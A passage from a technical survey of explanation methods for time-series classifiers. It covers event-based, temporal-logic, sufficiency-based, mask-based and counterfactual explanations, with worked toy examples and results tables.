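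Mekonnen and colleagues argue that an event shows what kind of behaviour a model used as evidence as well as where it found it, whereas a scored segment shows only where. LOMATCE also avoids cutting the series into fixed segments, whose width can change the explanations from LIME and SHAP, as Mekonnen (2025) notes in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*. Mekonnen and colleagues later built L2GTX to combine LOMATCE's explanations into class-level ones.

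The fill-in values also create events of their own. Putting zeros at steps 66 to 70 in a copy of the pulse detector's example series splits the pulse in two, so the copy has two rises and two falls instead of one of each. The linear model is then partly fitted to events that never occurred in the original. In the 2024 tests, the researchers explained 100 predictions on each of two datasets and measured how closely the linear model imitated the classifier, with 1 as the best possible score. On ECG200, a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeats, the mean score was 0.76 with zeros as the fill-in values and 0.67 with averages. On GunPoint, it was 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with averages, so the linear model often imitated the classifier only loosely. In the 2025 paper, LOMATCE picked out important stretches better than established methods on only some of the datasets.

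The linear model also adds up a separate contribution from each event group. It can assign scores to a peak and a trough, but it cannot represent that a class requires both, or that one must come before the other. LOMATCE experiments have so far used only series with one channel.

### Formulas for order and several channels

Signal Temporal Logic is a notation for conditions on signals over time, which engineers use to specify how machines should behave. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, use it to explain classifications. A formula combines simple conditions, such as "channel 1 is at least 0.5", with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator F means that something happens at some point in an interval, and G means that it holds throughout the interval. For example, a formula for a heated room is

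F[0,10] ( temperature ≥ 25 and G[0,60] temperature ≥ 22 )

The room reaches 25 degrees within the next 10 minutes and stays at 22 degrees or more for the 60 minutes after that.

Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if a series meets the condition and negative if it does not. Its size is the margin by which the series meets or misses the condition. For "channel 1 ≥ 0.5", the robustness at a given step is the value of channel 1 minus 0.5. F takes the largest robustness in its interval, while G takes the smallest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

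This notation can express what the heat maps of the order-dependent model left out. That model outputs A if a pulse on channel 1 comes before a dip on channel 2, and B if the dip comes first. The formula for A is

F ( channel 1 ≥ 0.5 and F ( channel 2 ≤ −0.5 ) )

This means that channel 1 is at least 0.5 at some point and that channel 2 is at most −0.5 then or later. Series A has its pulse at steps 21 to 30 and its dip at steps 61 to 70. During the pulse, both conditions hold with a margin of 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5. In series B, no dip follows the pulse, so at least one of the two conditions fails by 0.5 at every step and the robustness is −0.5.

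STELLE, the classifier in *Guided by Stars*, starts with a fixed list of formulas. Its developers generate the formulas at random, prefer short ones, and keep those that behave differently from formulas already on the list. For each new series, STELLE measures how well the series matches each formula and how unusual its robustness would be in the other classes. A small neural network turns these measurements into class probabilities.

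To explain a prediction, STELLE uses Integrated Gradients to score the formulas instead of the time steps. In the researchers' tests, it kept the most important formulas, up to 80% of the total score. It then adjusts their thresholds, negates any formula that does not hold for the series, simplifies the result and joins the formulas with "and". One explanation for ERing, the dataset of hand gestures, was

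F[30,40] ( x₁ ≥ 2.156 )

This means that the second of the four channels, which they number from 0, reaches at least 2.156 at some point from step 30 to step 40. Even short formulas are easy to misread. The researchers interpret another, "x₀ ≤ −1.9464", as the first channel staying low throughout the early part of the gesture. But without F or G, the condition applies only to the first time step.

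STELLE is only partly interpretable by design, although Ferfoglia and colleagues describe it that way. The formulas are readable, but a neural network combines them, and a post-hoc attribution method picks the ones to display. The adjusted thresholds may also differ from those the network used.

STELLE was less accurate than most of the 19 methods it was compared with. It averaged 64% on ten public datasets, compared with 79% for one of the most accurate methods. On atrial fibrillation, which has three classes, it scored 33%, no better than guessing. It did much better on three movement datasets, where the researchers also examined the formulas. The table gives the average length of the formulas, measured as the number of operators and conditions. The formula with F above has a length of two.

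| | ERing | BasicMotions | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELLE's accuracy | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Competitors' average accuracy | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| Length, correct predictions | 3.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Length, wrong predictions (formula for the predicted class) | 4.7 | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| Length, wrong predictions (formula for the true class) | 4.7 | 14.3 | 34.0 |
| Length, class-level formula | 8.7 | 30.2 | 101.8 |

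The notation can describe patterns across many channels, but the formulas for correct predictions often needed only one or two. They used an average of 1.3 channels on ERing, 2.1 on BasicMotions and 1.6 on Epilepsy.

Each local formula held for its own series and failed for every training series from other classes. The same was true when the classifier's prediction was wrong, whether the formula was for the predicted class or the true one. With adjustable thresholds, one can apparently always find a formula that separates one series from the others, so perfect separation does not show that the classifier used the formula.

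### Formulas that together cover a class

A formula that explains one gesture may not apply to another gesture from the same class. To describe a whole class, STELLE collects the local formulas for all the class's training series. A formula covers a series if the series' robustness for it lies outside the range found in all the other classes. STELLE looks for the group of formulas with the lowest total penalty that together cover all or nearly all of the series, where longer formulas have higher penalties. It then joins the chosen formulas with "or".

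Suppose a class has four series and four candidate formulas. The first formula covers series 1, 2 and 3 and has length 5. The second covers series 3 and 4 with length 3, the third covers series 1 and 2 with length 3, and the fourth covers all four series with length 12. The two formulas of length 3 together cover all four series with the smallest total length, 6. The result is a list of alternatives, each of which may describe only some members of the class.

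For one class of gestures in ERing, STELLE returned three alternative conditions. The first requires the second channel to reach at least 1.84 at some point from step 12 to step 19. The second adds that the third channel must stay at or below −0.33 from step 29 to step 38, which makes it redundant, because any series that meets it also meets the first. The third requires the fourth channel to be at least 1.57 at every step from 20 to 22 and to drop to −0.05 or lower at some point between 3 and 33 steps after each of them. A list of important time steps could not express this pattern of a high value followed by a low one.

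On ERing, the class formulas held for 67% of the series in their class, so a third of the gestures matched none of the alternatives in their formula. The formulas wrongly held for only about 1% of the series in other classes. On Epilepsy, the formulas held for 75% of the series in their class, but they are hardly readable because their average length is about 102.

STELLE also builds these formulas from the true labels of the training series, not from its own predictions. Ferfoglia and colleagues chose this so that errors in the model would not affect the descriptions. The formulas therefore describe the classes in the data, which is useful for studying gestures. Checking whether the classifier has learned something wrong about a class requires a description of its predictions instead.

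## The smallest part of a sequence that is enough

On artificial data, a two-step window covering 2% of the series was enough for XEM, but on eight real datasets its window covered the whole series. Short explanations are easier to read, but they only help if they contain enough to account for the prediction. The same prediction can have a very short or a very long explanation, depending on what "enough" means.

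### Four quantities

Let c(X) be the class that a model predicts for the series X. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The smallest part that keeps the prediction is the smallest set S of values for which c(X[S]) = c(X). X[S] has the original values in S and fill-in values everywhere else.
- The parts that support the prediction are all the values that belong to a minimal set of this kind, meaning one that no longer keeps the prediction if it loses any value.
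- The smallest part whose removal changes the prediction is the smallest set R for which c(X[−R]) ≠ c(X). X[−R] has fill-in values only in R.
- The smallest edit that changes the prediction is the series X′ closest to X for which c(X′) ≠ c(X).

A set S that keeps the prediction is a sufficient part. The definition above tests only one way of completing the series, with the chosen fill-in values. A stricter definition requires that

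c(Z) = c(X) for every series Z that has the same values as X in S.

A part that passes this test is enough whatever the rest of the series contains. Under the strict definition, R is a removal set if any choice of new values for R changes the class. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give both strict definitions for sequences of events. They call a minimal sufficient part an abductive explanation and a minimal removal set a contrastive explanation.

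The table applies the definitions to the pulse detector, which outputs "pulse" if any value on channel 1 exceeds 0.5. The "pulse" series has 20 raised values at steps 61 to 80, and the "no pulse" series contains only zeros.

| | "Pulse", zeros as fill-in | "Pulse", hidden values can be anything | "No pulse", zeros as fill-in | "No pulse", hidden values can be anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part that keeps the prediction | 1 value | 1 value | Nothing | All 100 values of channel 1 |
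| All values that support it | 20 | 20 | None | 100 |
| Smallest part whose removal changes it | 20 values | 20 values | Does not exist | 1 value |
| Smallest edit that changes it | Lower 20 values to 0.5 | Same | Raise 1 value just above 0.5 | Same |

One raised value is enough for the classifier to predict "pulse", but undoing the prediction requires changing all 20 raised values. A reader who sees one value as the explanation might wrongly expect the prediction to change if that value were removed.

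Replacing hidden values with zeros never changes a "no pulse" output, so any part of the sequence counts as enough. If hidden values can be anything, an explanation must show all 100 values of channel 1, because any hidden step could contain a raised value. A class that a model defines by the absence of something therefore has no short sufficient window. The GunPoint classifier that timeXplain explained has the same problem, because it relied on a missing dip.

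A fill-in value of 0.6 does the same for "pulse", where the smallest sufficient part then contains nothing.

Under the strict definitions, a part that guarantees the prediction must share at least one value with every removal set. Otherwise, someone could keep the part, change the removal set and get a different class. Fionda and colleagues prove for event sequences that every abductive explanation is a minimal set that overlaps all the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The pulse detector follows the same pattern. The "pulse" prediction has 20 abductive explanations of one value each and one contrastive explanation of 20 values, while the "no pulse" prediction has one abductive explanation of 100 values and 100 contrastive explanations of one value each.

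The strict definition can also reveal evidence that a test with zeros misses. Series A has a pulse on channel 1 at steps 21 to 30 and a dip on channel 2 at steps 61 to 70, and the order-dependent model outputs A because the pulse comes first. If hidden values are replaced with zeros, two values are enough, one from the pulse and one from the dip. If hidden values can be anything, they could include an earlier dip, so the smallest sufficient part also includes channel 2 at steps 1 to 21, for a total of 23 values. The extra 21 values are all zeros, and they show that no dip came before the pulse.

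### Cutting out a stretch

Marcinkevičs, Kelk and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Important Subsequences in Electrocardiogram Beats Using the Nearest Neighbour Algorithm*, looked for the shortest stretch whose removal changes the predicted class. Their nearest-neighbour classifier used dynamic time warping, which can compare series of different lengths, so they could cut the stretch out and join the two ends without filling the gap. The search tries every stretch of one step, then every stretch of two steps, and so on, until removing one changes the prediction. It considers only unbroken stretches, because a series of n steps has 2ⁿ subsets of steps but only about n²/2 unbroken stretches.

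This restriction matters when the evidence lies in separate places. Suppose the pulse detector could read shorter series and one series had pulses at steps 11 to 15 and 81 to 85. The search would return steps 11 to 85, 75 steps of which only ten matter. For a series classified as "no pulse", the search would find nothing, because cutting steps out never creates a pulse.

The researchers found that the shortest stretch alone was often hard to interpret. They therefore gave each time step i a relevance score based on every stretch that changes the class:

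r(i) = Σ 1/|Q|,

where the sum runs over all such stretches Q that contain step i, and |Q| is the length of Q. Steps that belong to many short stretches score highest.

They tried this on 16 heartbeats from healthy people and patients with a rare heart disease, and judged the scores by eye. In the patients' beats, high scores were often around the S wave (the downward deflection after the main spike) and sometimes around the P or T wave, which fits a cardiologist's description of the disease. In almost all the healthy beats, high scores were around the T wave. Some beats had scores with no clear pattern, including one from a patient without the inverted T wave that the disease usually causes.

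### Masks with a size limit

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, searches for a small sufficient part by optimisation. It gives every value a coefficient m(t, d) between 0 and 1 and replaces the value with

m(t, d) × x(t, d) + (1 − m(t, d)) × μ(t, d),

where μ(t, d) is, in one version, the average of the same channel over nearby time steps. A coefficient of 1 leaves the value unchanged, and a coefficient of 0 replaces it with the local average. The user chooses the fraction a of values to keep. Dynamask then looks for the mask that changes the model's output least, with a penalty for masks that do not have a fraction a of their coefficients at 1 and the rest at 0. Trying different fractions gives the smallest one that is enough:

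a* = min { a : L(Mₐ) < ε }

Here Mₐ is the best mask for the fraction a, L(Mₐ) is the error it causes in the output, and ε is the largest error the user accepts.

In one test, series had 200 time steps and three channels, and the labels depended on exactly one channel at each step, so a perfect mask would mark a third of the values. Dynamask marked 32%, while Integrated Gradients marked 87%. Integrated Gradients found more of the relevant values, with an average recall of 0.78 against Dynamask's 0.70, but its average precision was 0.56 against Dynamask's 0.88.

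The local average is a smoother substitute than zero, but it can preserve the evidence it should hide. If μ averages 11 steps, replacing every value of the pulse detector's "pulse" series with μ still leaves steps 66 to 75 at 1, because the average there covers only raised values. The output stays at "pulse", so the smallest sufficient part is empty. An average over 61 steps would flatten the middle of the pulse to about 0.33, and the mask would have to keep some of the original values.

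Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, start from the information bottleneck principle, which looks for a part X′ of the series that minimises

I(X; X′) − αI(X′; Y).

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Y is the class. The first term penalises explanations that contain too much of the series, and the second rewards information about the class. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long series, and the principle can also favour explanations that make no sense to a person. TimeX++ therefore minimises a different loss:

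L = L_LC + αL_M + β(L_KL + L_dr)

One network gives each value a probability π of staying in the explanation, and a second network builds a complete new series around the selected part. L_LC measures the difference between the original classifier's outputs for the new series and for X. L_M penalises jumps in π over time and values of π far from a preset level r. L_KL keeps the new series close to the distribution of real data, and L_dr keeps it close to a copy of X with random noise in the hidden places.

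The researchers set r to 0.5 in all their experiments. This makes the penalty on π lowest when every value has an even chance of staying in the explanation, so TimeX++ does not really search for the smallest sufficient part. Its selections still contain much of what the classifiers used. In a dataset of brain recordings, hiding the values with the lowest scores did not reduce the classifier's AUROC. In a dataset of boiler measurements, the classifier's performance score was 0.36 to 0.39 after hiding the 10% of values with the highest scores, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 after hiding a random 10%.

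Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Information Retention for Time-Series Explanations*, argue that existing explanations tend to be redundant, including irrelevant patterns, or incomplete, missing important ones. They define both faults using conditional mutual information, the information that two quantities share once a third is known. Their method, ORTE, learns a mask of zeros and ones that balances low redundancy against completeness. Its explanations were more accurate and complete than those of earlier methods on artificial and real data.

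For the pulse detector, a single raised value determines the prediction, so a strict measure of redundancy would count the other 19 as unnecessary. Most users would still want to see the whole pulse, which may be one reason to select whole segments, as *TimeSeg* does. The paper argues that explanations made of separate points are often fragmented and confusing.

There may also be no single best selection. *Sparseness-Optimized Feature Importance for Time Series Classification* ranks segments, ideally expert-defined ones, by how fast the model degrades as they are hidden one after another. The paper proves that the best ranking is unique if the effects of the segments add up, and that several rankings can be equally good if they don't. The effects don't add up for the pulse detector with ten-step segments, so ranking steps 61 to 70 first is as good as ranking steps 71 to 80 first.

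### Proving that a part is enough

Dynamask and TimeX++ test a mask with particular replacement values, so they cannot establish that the selected part is enough whatever the rest contains. For neural networks, a program called a verifier can sometimes do so by proving that no input within a given range changes the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a part as sufficient if the prediction holds whenever the values outside it stay within a set radius of their originals. The basic algorithm starts with the whole input and tries to drop one value at a time. If the verifier proves that the values still kept are sufficient, the algorithm leaves the dropped value out. Otherwise, it puts the value back.

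Checking the steps of the "pulse" series in order would leave only channel 1 at step 80, and checking them in reverse would leave only step 61. Both results are minimal and equally correct. The algorithm needs one check per value, so a twelve-lead PTB-XL recording would need 60,000 checks.

The choice of radius affects the result as much as the choice of fill-in value does. With a radius of 0.4, the raised values cannot fall below 0.6 and the zeros cannot rise above 0.4, so both "pulse" and "no pulse" hold even when no values are shown. With a radius of 0.6, "pulse" requires showing one value and "no pulse" requires showing all 100.

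For sequences of events, Fionda and colleagues compute strict explanations without a radius. The models they explain are formulas in a temporal logic similar to the one STELLE uses, but for events that either happen or don't. One formula requires a delivery robot to eventually serve every request and to charge immediately after every low-battery warning. In one two-step sequence, a request arrives at each step, a low-battery warning comes at the second, and the robot neither delivers nor charges. The warning alone is enough to guarantee a violation, because no step remains in which to charge.

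The same example shows that a minimal set need not be the smallest. Fionda and colleagues give a contrastive explanation with three changes: adding a delivery at the first step, removing the second request and removing the low battery. None of the three can be dropped. But adding a delivery at the second step and removing the low battery also satisfies the formula, with only two changes.

They tested their program on six sets of real event records. It found every explanation within the time limit for 1,053 of 3,422 cases. In those cases, the median abductive explanation contained four to six observations, depending on the set, and the median contrastive explanation contained 12 to 20. The median number of abductive explanations per case ranged from 12 to 177 across the sets. The high failure rate is not surprising, because they prove that even checking whether a part is enough is coNP-complete,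 so no known method is fast in every case.

A user with 177 valid explanations needs a way to choose or combine them. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which concerns simple machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time, describes formal feature attribution, which scores a value by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. In the "pulse" series, each raised value appears in one of 20 explanations and scores 0.05, the same as its Shapley value. In the "no pulse" series, each value on channel 1 scores 1, while its Shapley value with zeros as the fill-in is 0. The formal score therefore captures evidence of absence that the Shapley value misses.

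*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that guaranteed explanations can be too large for people to take in. A probabilistic explanation requires only that the prediction holds with a chosen probability when the hidden values are random. Suppose each hidden value on channel 1 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 0.5, independently of the others. If the explanation shows no values, "no pulse" holds with a probability of about 90%. Showing 49 values raises this to 95%, and showing 90 raises it to 99%. A user who accepts a small risk of error can read a shorter explanation, but its length depends on the distribution assumed for the hidden values.

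### The smallest edit

Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025) introduced CONFETTI in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*. Like Native Guide, it builds counterfactuals by copying values from a real series.

1. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest reference series that the model assigns to another class c with a probability of at least θ.
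2. It scores the neighbour's time steps with a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM, and finds the two-step window with the highest total score.
3. It copies the neighbour's values in that window, on all channels, into the original series. If the model does not then give class c a probability of at least θ, it searches again with a window one step longer.
4. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate solutions, to choose which individual values in the window to copy. It also tries shorter windows.

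The genetic algorithm has three objectives for a candidate X′:

maximise P(c | X′), minimise (number of changed values)/(T × D), and minimise d(X, X′), subject to P(c | X′) ≥ θ.

A weight α then selects one of the candidates, with a low α favouring few changes and a high α favouring a confident prediction. The researchers prove that the result never changes more values than the window they first copied. They do not prove that it is the smallest possible edit, and the method can copy values from only one neighbour, at the same time steps.

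The tests of CONFETTI used seven public datasets and two kinds of neural network. The table gives averages for one kind, a fully convolutional network. Confidence is 1 minus the probability of the original class.

| Method | Values changed | Confidence | Edits that changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETS (copies shapelets) | 98% | 0.76 | 77% |
| TSEvo (evolutionary search) | 99% | 0.80 | 80% |
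| CoMTE (copies whole channels) | 46% | 0.86 | 93% |
| CONFETTI, α = 0, θ = 0.51 | 12% | 0.59 | 100% |
| CONFETTI, α = 0.5, θ = 0.51 | 15% | 0.69 | 100% |
| CONFETTI, α = 0.5, θ = 0.95 | 19% | 0.97 | 100% |

Raising θ from 0.51 to 0.95 added only four percentage points to the share of changed values, so a confident counterfactual needed only slightly more changes than a borderline one. The share also varied by dataset. With α at 0, CONFETTI changed 6% of the values in the racket sports recordings (about ten out of 180) but 18% in the recordings of basic movements (about 107 out of 600).

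*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, which extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, retested CONFETTI on other datasets with a Transformer network. The table gives the results on two of them. Confidence is the probability of the target class, and the last column is the average absolute change over all values in the series.

| Dataset and method | Edits that reached the target class | Confidence | Values changed | Average change |
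|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, M-CELS | 23% | 0.24 | 2% | 0.013 |
| ECG, CONFETTI | 98% | 0.51 | 29% | 0.080 |
| ECG, TimeX++ | 85% | 0.85 | 8% | 0.251 |
| Brain recordings, M-CELS | 10% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Brain recordings, CONFETTI | 80% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.212 |
| Brain recordings, TimeX++ | 95% | 0.92 | 14% | 0.255 |

M-CELS makes the smallest edits but usually fails to change the class. On the ECGs, TimeX++ changes fewer than a third as many values as CONFETTI, but its total change is three times as large, so the choice between them depends on whether "smallest" means the fewest values changed or the smallest total change. CONFETTI's confidence of about 0.5 probably reflects a threshold of 0.51, since its developers reached 0.97 with a threshold of 0.95.

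Counterfactuals near the boundary between two classes are fragile. With random noise added to half of the time steps, more than 80% of the TimeX++ counterfactuals on two artificial datasets were still classified as the target class, while CONFETTI's success rate fell sharply. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *TriShGAN* that a borderline counterfactual may stop working after the model is retrained.

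They also object to copying from a neighbour, because replacing part of one patient's record with part of another's is impractical. Their method instead trains a network to generate the changes, with a loss term meant to move the result deeper into the target class.

Copying real values does not guarantee a realistic series. For the "no pulse" series, CONFETTI could change the output by copying one raised value from a neighbour with a pulse. The result would be as unrealistic as the one-step dip that moves series A into class B. The developers measured realism by checking whether a counterfactual's nearest neighbours belong to the same class. All the methods scored 0.99, so this measure could not distinguish between them.

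### Fill-in values that create unnatural series

Hiding values has the same problem, because a classifier learns from complete, natural series, and a series with 90% of its values set to zero may be unlike anything in its training data. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the loss of the hidden values or the unfamiliar input.

Liu and colleagues measured how far different replacements move a dataset from its original distribution, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On one artificial dataset, the divergence was 0.40 for zeros, 0.32 for averages, 0.50 for random noise and 0.06 for the series that TimeX++ generates. On another, the generated series were hardly better than averages, with a divergence of 0.54 compared with 0.57.

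The choice of replacement values can change the conclusion. On the brain recordings, the classifier's performance score was 0.85 when averages replaced the 10% of values that TimeX++ scored highest, but 0.36 when zeros replaced the same values. Someone who tried only averages would conclude that those values hardly mattered.

Realistic generated replacements can contain the evidence that the test should hide. In TimeX++, the network that builds the new series receives all of X, including the hidden values. It could in principle write a pulse back into the series, and the classifier would then output "pulse" even if the selected part contained none of it. The term L_dr limits this by keeping the new series close to a noise-filled copy. Without L_dr, the method's AUPRC on ECGs with labelled regions fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Removing the term that makes the series realistic lowered it only to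 0.64, so realism contributed little to this result.

Strict sufficiency avoids choosing a fill-in value, but it does so by allowing every possible series, including ones that could never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring dependencies between features can produce many redundant explanations, and they propose definitions that take these dependencies into account. For example, if a value on channel 1 exceeds 0.5 in real data only as part of a run of at least 20 raised values, zeros at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 rule out a pulse anywhere. Those five values would then be enough for "no pulse", instead of 100. They still span most of the series, so even this explanation is not a short window.

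### When the selected positions give away the class

Another way to handle unnatural inputs is to train a model on them. TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++, adjusts a copy of the classifier so that it can handle masked series. This method needs access to the network's internals, and the copy may not behave like the original. The method also allows a kind of leakage that Liu and colleagues call signalling.

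Suppose a network reads the whole series and selects one value to show. It always selects channel 2 at step 1 for "pulse" and channel 2 at step 2 for "no pulse". A second model that receives the selected value and its position could learn this code and classify every series correctly from 0.5% of the table, even though the pulse detector does not use channel 2. This explanation scores well under the information bottleneck because it contains everything about the class and almost nothing else about the series. Liu and colleagues describe a similar code that uses large values for one class and small values for the other.

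Their solution is to give the selected part to the original classifier, which has never learned the code. With zeros elsewhere, the pulse detector outputs "no pulse" for both selections. This exposes the false explanation of "pulse", but the false explanation of "no pulse" still passes, because any part of that series is sufficient when the rest is filled with zeros. The strict test rejects both explanations, since the hidden values on channel 1 could change either output.

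The remedies for unnatural inputs and for leakage therefore conflict. Retraining makes masked series familiar to the model but lets it learn from the positions of the mask. Keeping the original classifier prevents this, but the masked series are then unfamiliar to it. TimeSliver's retraining test has the same leakage risk, because the zeros it writes into a series also mark which time steps it kept. A selector that had to keep the same time steps in every series could not signal the class through its choice, but it also could not follow a pulse whose position varies between series.

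## From explanations of single series to explanations of a class

Averaging the heat maps of a class's members, the simplest way to explain the class, also fails when the position of a pulse varies. Suppose five series each have a 20-step pulse of height 1 on channel 1, at steps 1 to 20 in the first series, 21 to 40 in the second, and so on up to 81 to 100. The pulse detector outputs "pulse" for all five. With zeros as fill-in values, each raised value has a Shapley value of 0.05 and everything else scores 0. Each step on channel 1 is raised in only one of the five series, so its mean score is 0.05/5 = 0.01. The average map is therefore flat on channel 1 and zero on channel 2. It shows that channel 1 matters, but not that a single value above 0.5 is enough for "pulse". Averaging the series themselves also fails, because their mean has a constant height of 0.2 on channel 1, which the detector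 classifies as "no pulse".

Averaging activation maps across a class suits data in which the same event always falls in the same place. Mekonnen cites an earlier method, from work on X-ray diffraction, that averages the maps of all training series in a class. Each position in a diffraction sequence is an angle, so a peak at a given position means much the same in every recording.

*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) avoids averaging by showing each series' attribution as a point on a plot, with similar attributions close together. Users can alter a series and see where its point moves. But the five pulse maps have no highlighted step in common, so they are all equally far apart and would not form a group.

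Researchers have tried four other ways to explain a class: showing a few well-chosen series, merging local explanations that describe the same event, training a simple model to imitate the classifier on all inputs, and building a classifier whose parts apply to every series from the start.

### Choosing which series to show

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also proposed SP-LIME, which picks a small set of inputs whose explanations together represent the model. It starts from a table W with one row per input and one column per unit, where W(i, j) is the absolute weight of unit j in the explanation of input i. Each unit gets a global importance:

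I(j) = √( Σᵢ W(i, j) )

The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. A set of inputs covers a unit if the unit has a nonzero weight in the explanation of at least one of those inputs, and the set's coverage is the total importance of the units it covers. Finding the set of B inputs with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage most. This greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

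The method works well for text, because a word means much the same in every document. In one test, a classifier sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training documents, 99% of them about atheism. A version trained on cleaned data did worse than the original on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on new websites about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). Ribeiro and colleagues showed people without machine learning expertise a few explanations from each version and asked which would do better in the real world. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75% chose correctly when the documents were picked at random, and more did when SP-LIME picked them.

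SP-LIME is hard to apply to time series because the columns of W may not mean the same thing from one series to the next. If the columns are ten-step segments, each of the five pulses fills two segments that no other pulse touches. The five explanations then share no segments, so SP-LIME needs a budget of five to cover them, and the user reads essentially the same explanation five times. If one column meant "pulse on channel 1", a single series would cover it. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed the same problem with image patches.

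SP-LIME also has to explain every input before it can choose which ones to show. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes, so explaining 1,000 would have taken about a week.

Prototypes are another way to show a class through examples. One real pulse series is a fair prototype of the "pulse" class, but it does not show which of its properties matter. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that a pulse has to last 20 steps or start at step 61. Several prototypes with pulses in different places would show that the start can vary, but the reader could still think that every pulse lasts 20 steps.

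### Merging events across series

L2GTX, from March 2026, uses events to make the columns comparable. Mekonnen and colleagues first draw 15 random series from each class, or 30 for larger datasets. They explain each series with LOMATCE, which scores groups of similar rises, falls, peaks and troughs, and they keep the groups with the largest scores.

They then merge groups from different series. A group's centre is the average of its events, for example their average time and value if they are peaks. For each kind of event separately, the method starts with every group on its own and repeatedly joins the closest ones, recording the distance of each merge. The user chooses a percentile p, and L2GTX undoes the merges whose distance exceeds

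τ = the p-th percentile of all merge distances.

With p = 95, only the most distant merges are undone, so few clusters remain. Each series i then gets a score for each merged cluster j, which is the sum of the LOMATCE scores of its groups in that cluster:

M(i, j) = Σ score(C), over the groups C of series i that belong to cluster j

L2GTX computes the importance of cluster j with SP-LIME's formula, I(j) = √( Σᵢ |M(i, j)| ). It then selects up to B series one at a time, each time choosing the series that adds the most importance from clusters that no chosen series covers yet. Series i covers cluster j if M(i, j) > 0. The table gives a made-up example with four series.

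| | Peak near step 40 | Fall near step 50 | Trough near step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Series 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Series 3 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Series 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Importance I(j) | √1.44 = 1.2 | √0.36 = 0.6 | √0.16 = 0.4 |

Series 2 comes first because it covers the peak and the fall, which adds 1.8. Series 1 and 3 would then add nothing, so series 4 comes next and adds 0.4. With a budget of one series, the trough would not be covered.

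Finally, L2GTX pools the events of the chosen series in each cluster and reports the mean and standard deviation of their attributes:

μ = (1/n) Σ a(e) and σ = √( (1/n) Σ (a(e) − μ)² ),

where a(e) is an attribute of event e, such as its time, and n is the number of events. The class summary is a list of entries such as "peak at step 40 ± 3 with value 1.8 ± 0.2", each with its share of the total importance. For rises and falls, it gives the start and duration but not the slope, so a gentle rise and a steep one can look the same.

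The importance formula sums absolute values, which causes two problems. Coverage counts only positive scores, so a cluster that counts against the prediction in every series can rank as very important without ever influencing which series L2GTX picks. Noise also can't cancel out. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes this for text, where a word like "the" can collect enough small, noisy scores to rank near the top. In L2GTX, an irrelevant peak that scores 0.05 in each of 15 series gets an importance of √0.75 = 0.87, which is higher than the √0.6 = 0.77 of a decisive event that scores 0.6 in a single series.

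Mekonnen and colleagues trained two networks, a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a version with an added memory component (LSTM-FCN), on six single-channel datasets, and they describe the class summaries for two of them. In the Coffee dataset, whose "steps" are positions in a light spectrum, both networks relied on steps 210 to 240. The Robusta summary consists mainly of high peaks there, while the Arabica summary has lower peaks and some troughs. This fits the chemistry, since Robusta samples tend to have stronger intensities overall. In ECG200, the summary for normal heartbeats has many events of moderate importance, while the one for heart attacks has a few pronounced swings. The researchers take the match with domain knowledge as support, but it is weak evidence that the summaries reflect how the networks classify, because a summary of the training data alone would probably match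 too.

Both datasets also suit the method because their events are roughly aligned. The pulse series are harder because their rises start at different steps. Four of them contain a rise, at step 20, 40, 60 or 80, while the series with its pulse at steps 1 to 20 has none because it starts with the pulse. If L2GTX merges the four rises, it reports a rise at step 50 ± 22, although no rise starts at step 50 and the detector's output does not depend on position. If it keeps them apart, it lists them as four unrelated events.

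### A score that does not depend on the summary

Mekonnen and colleagues measure what they call global faithfulness with the formula

GF(S) = (1/|S|) Σ R²(x), over the series x in the chosen set S.

R² measures how well LOMATCE's linear model fits the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one series, where 1 is a perfect fit. The table gives R² with little merging (p = 25) and with heavy merging (p = 95).

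| Dataset | FCN, p = 25 | FCN, p = 95 | LSTM-FCN, p = 25 | LSTM-FCN, p = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GunPoint | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| Coffee | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.617 | 0.608 |
| FordA | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| FordB | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.655 |
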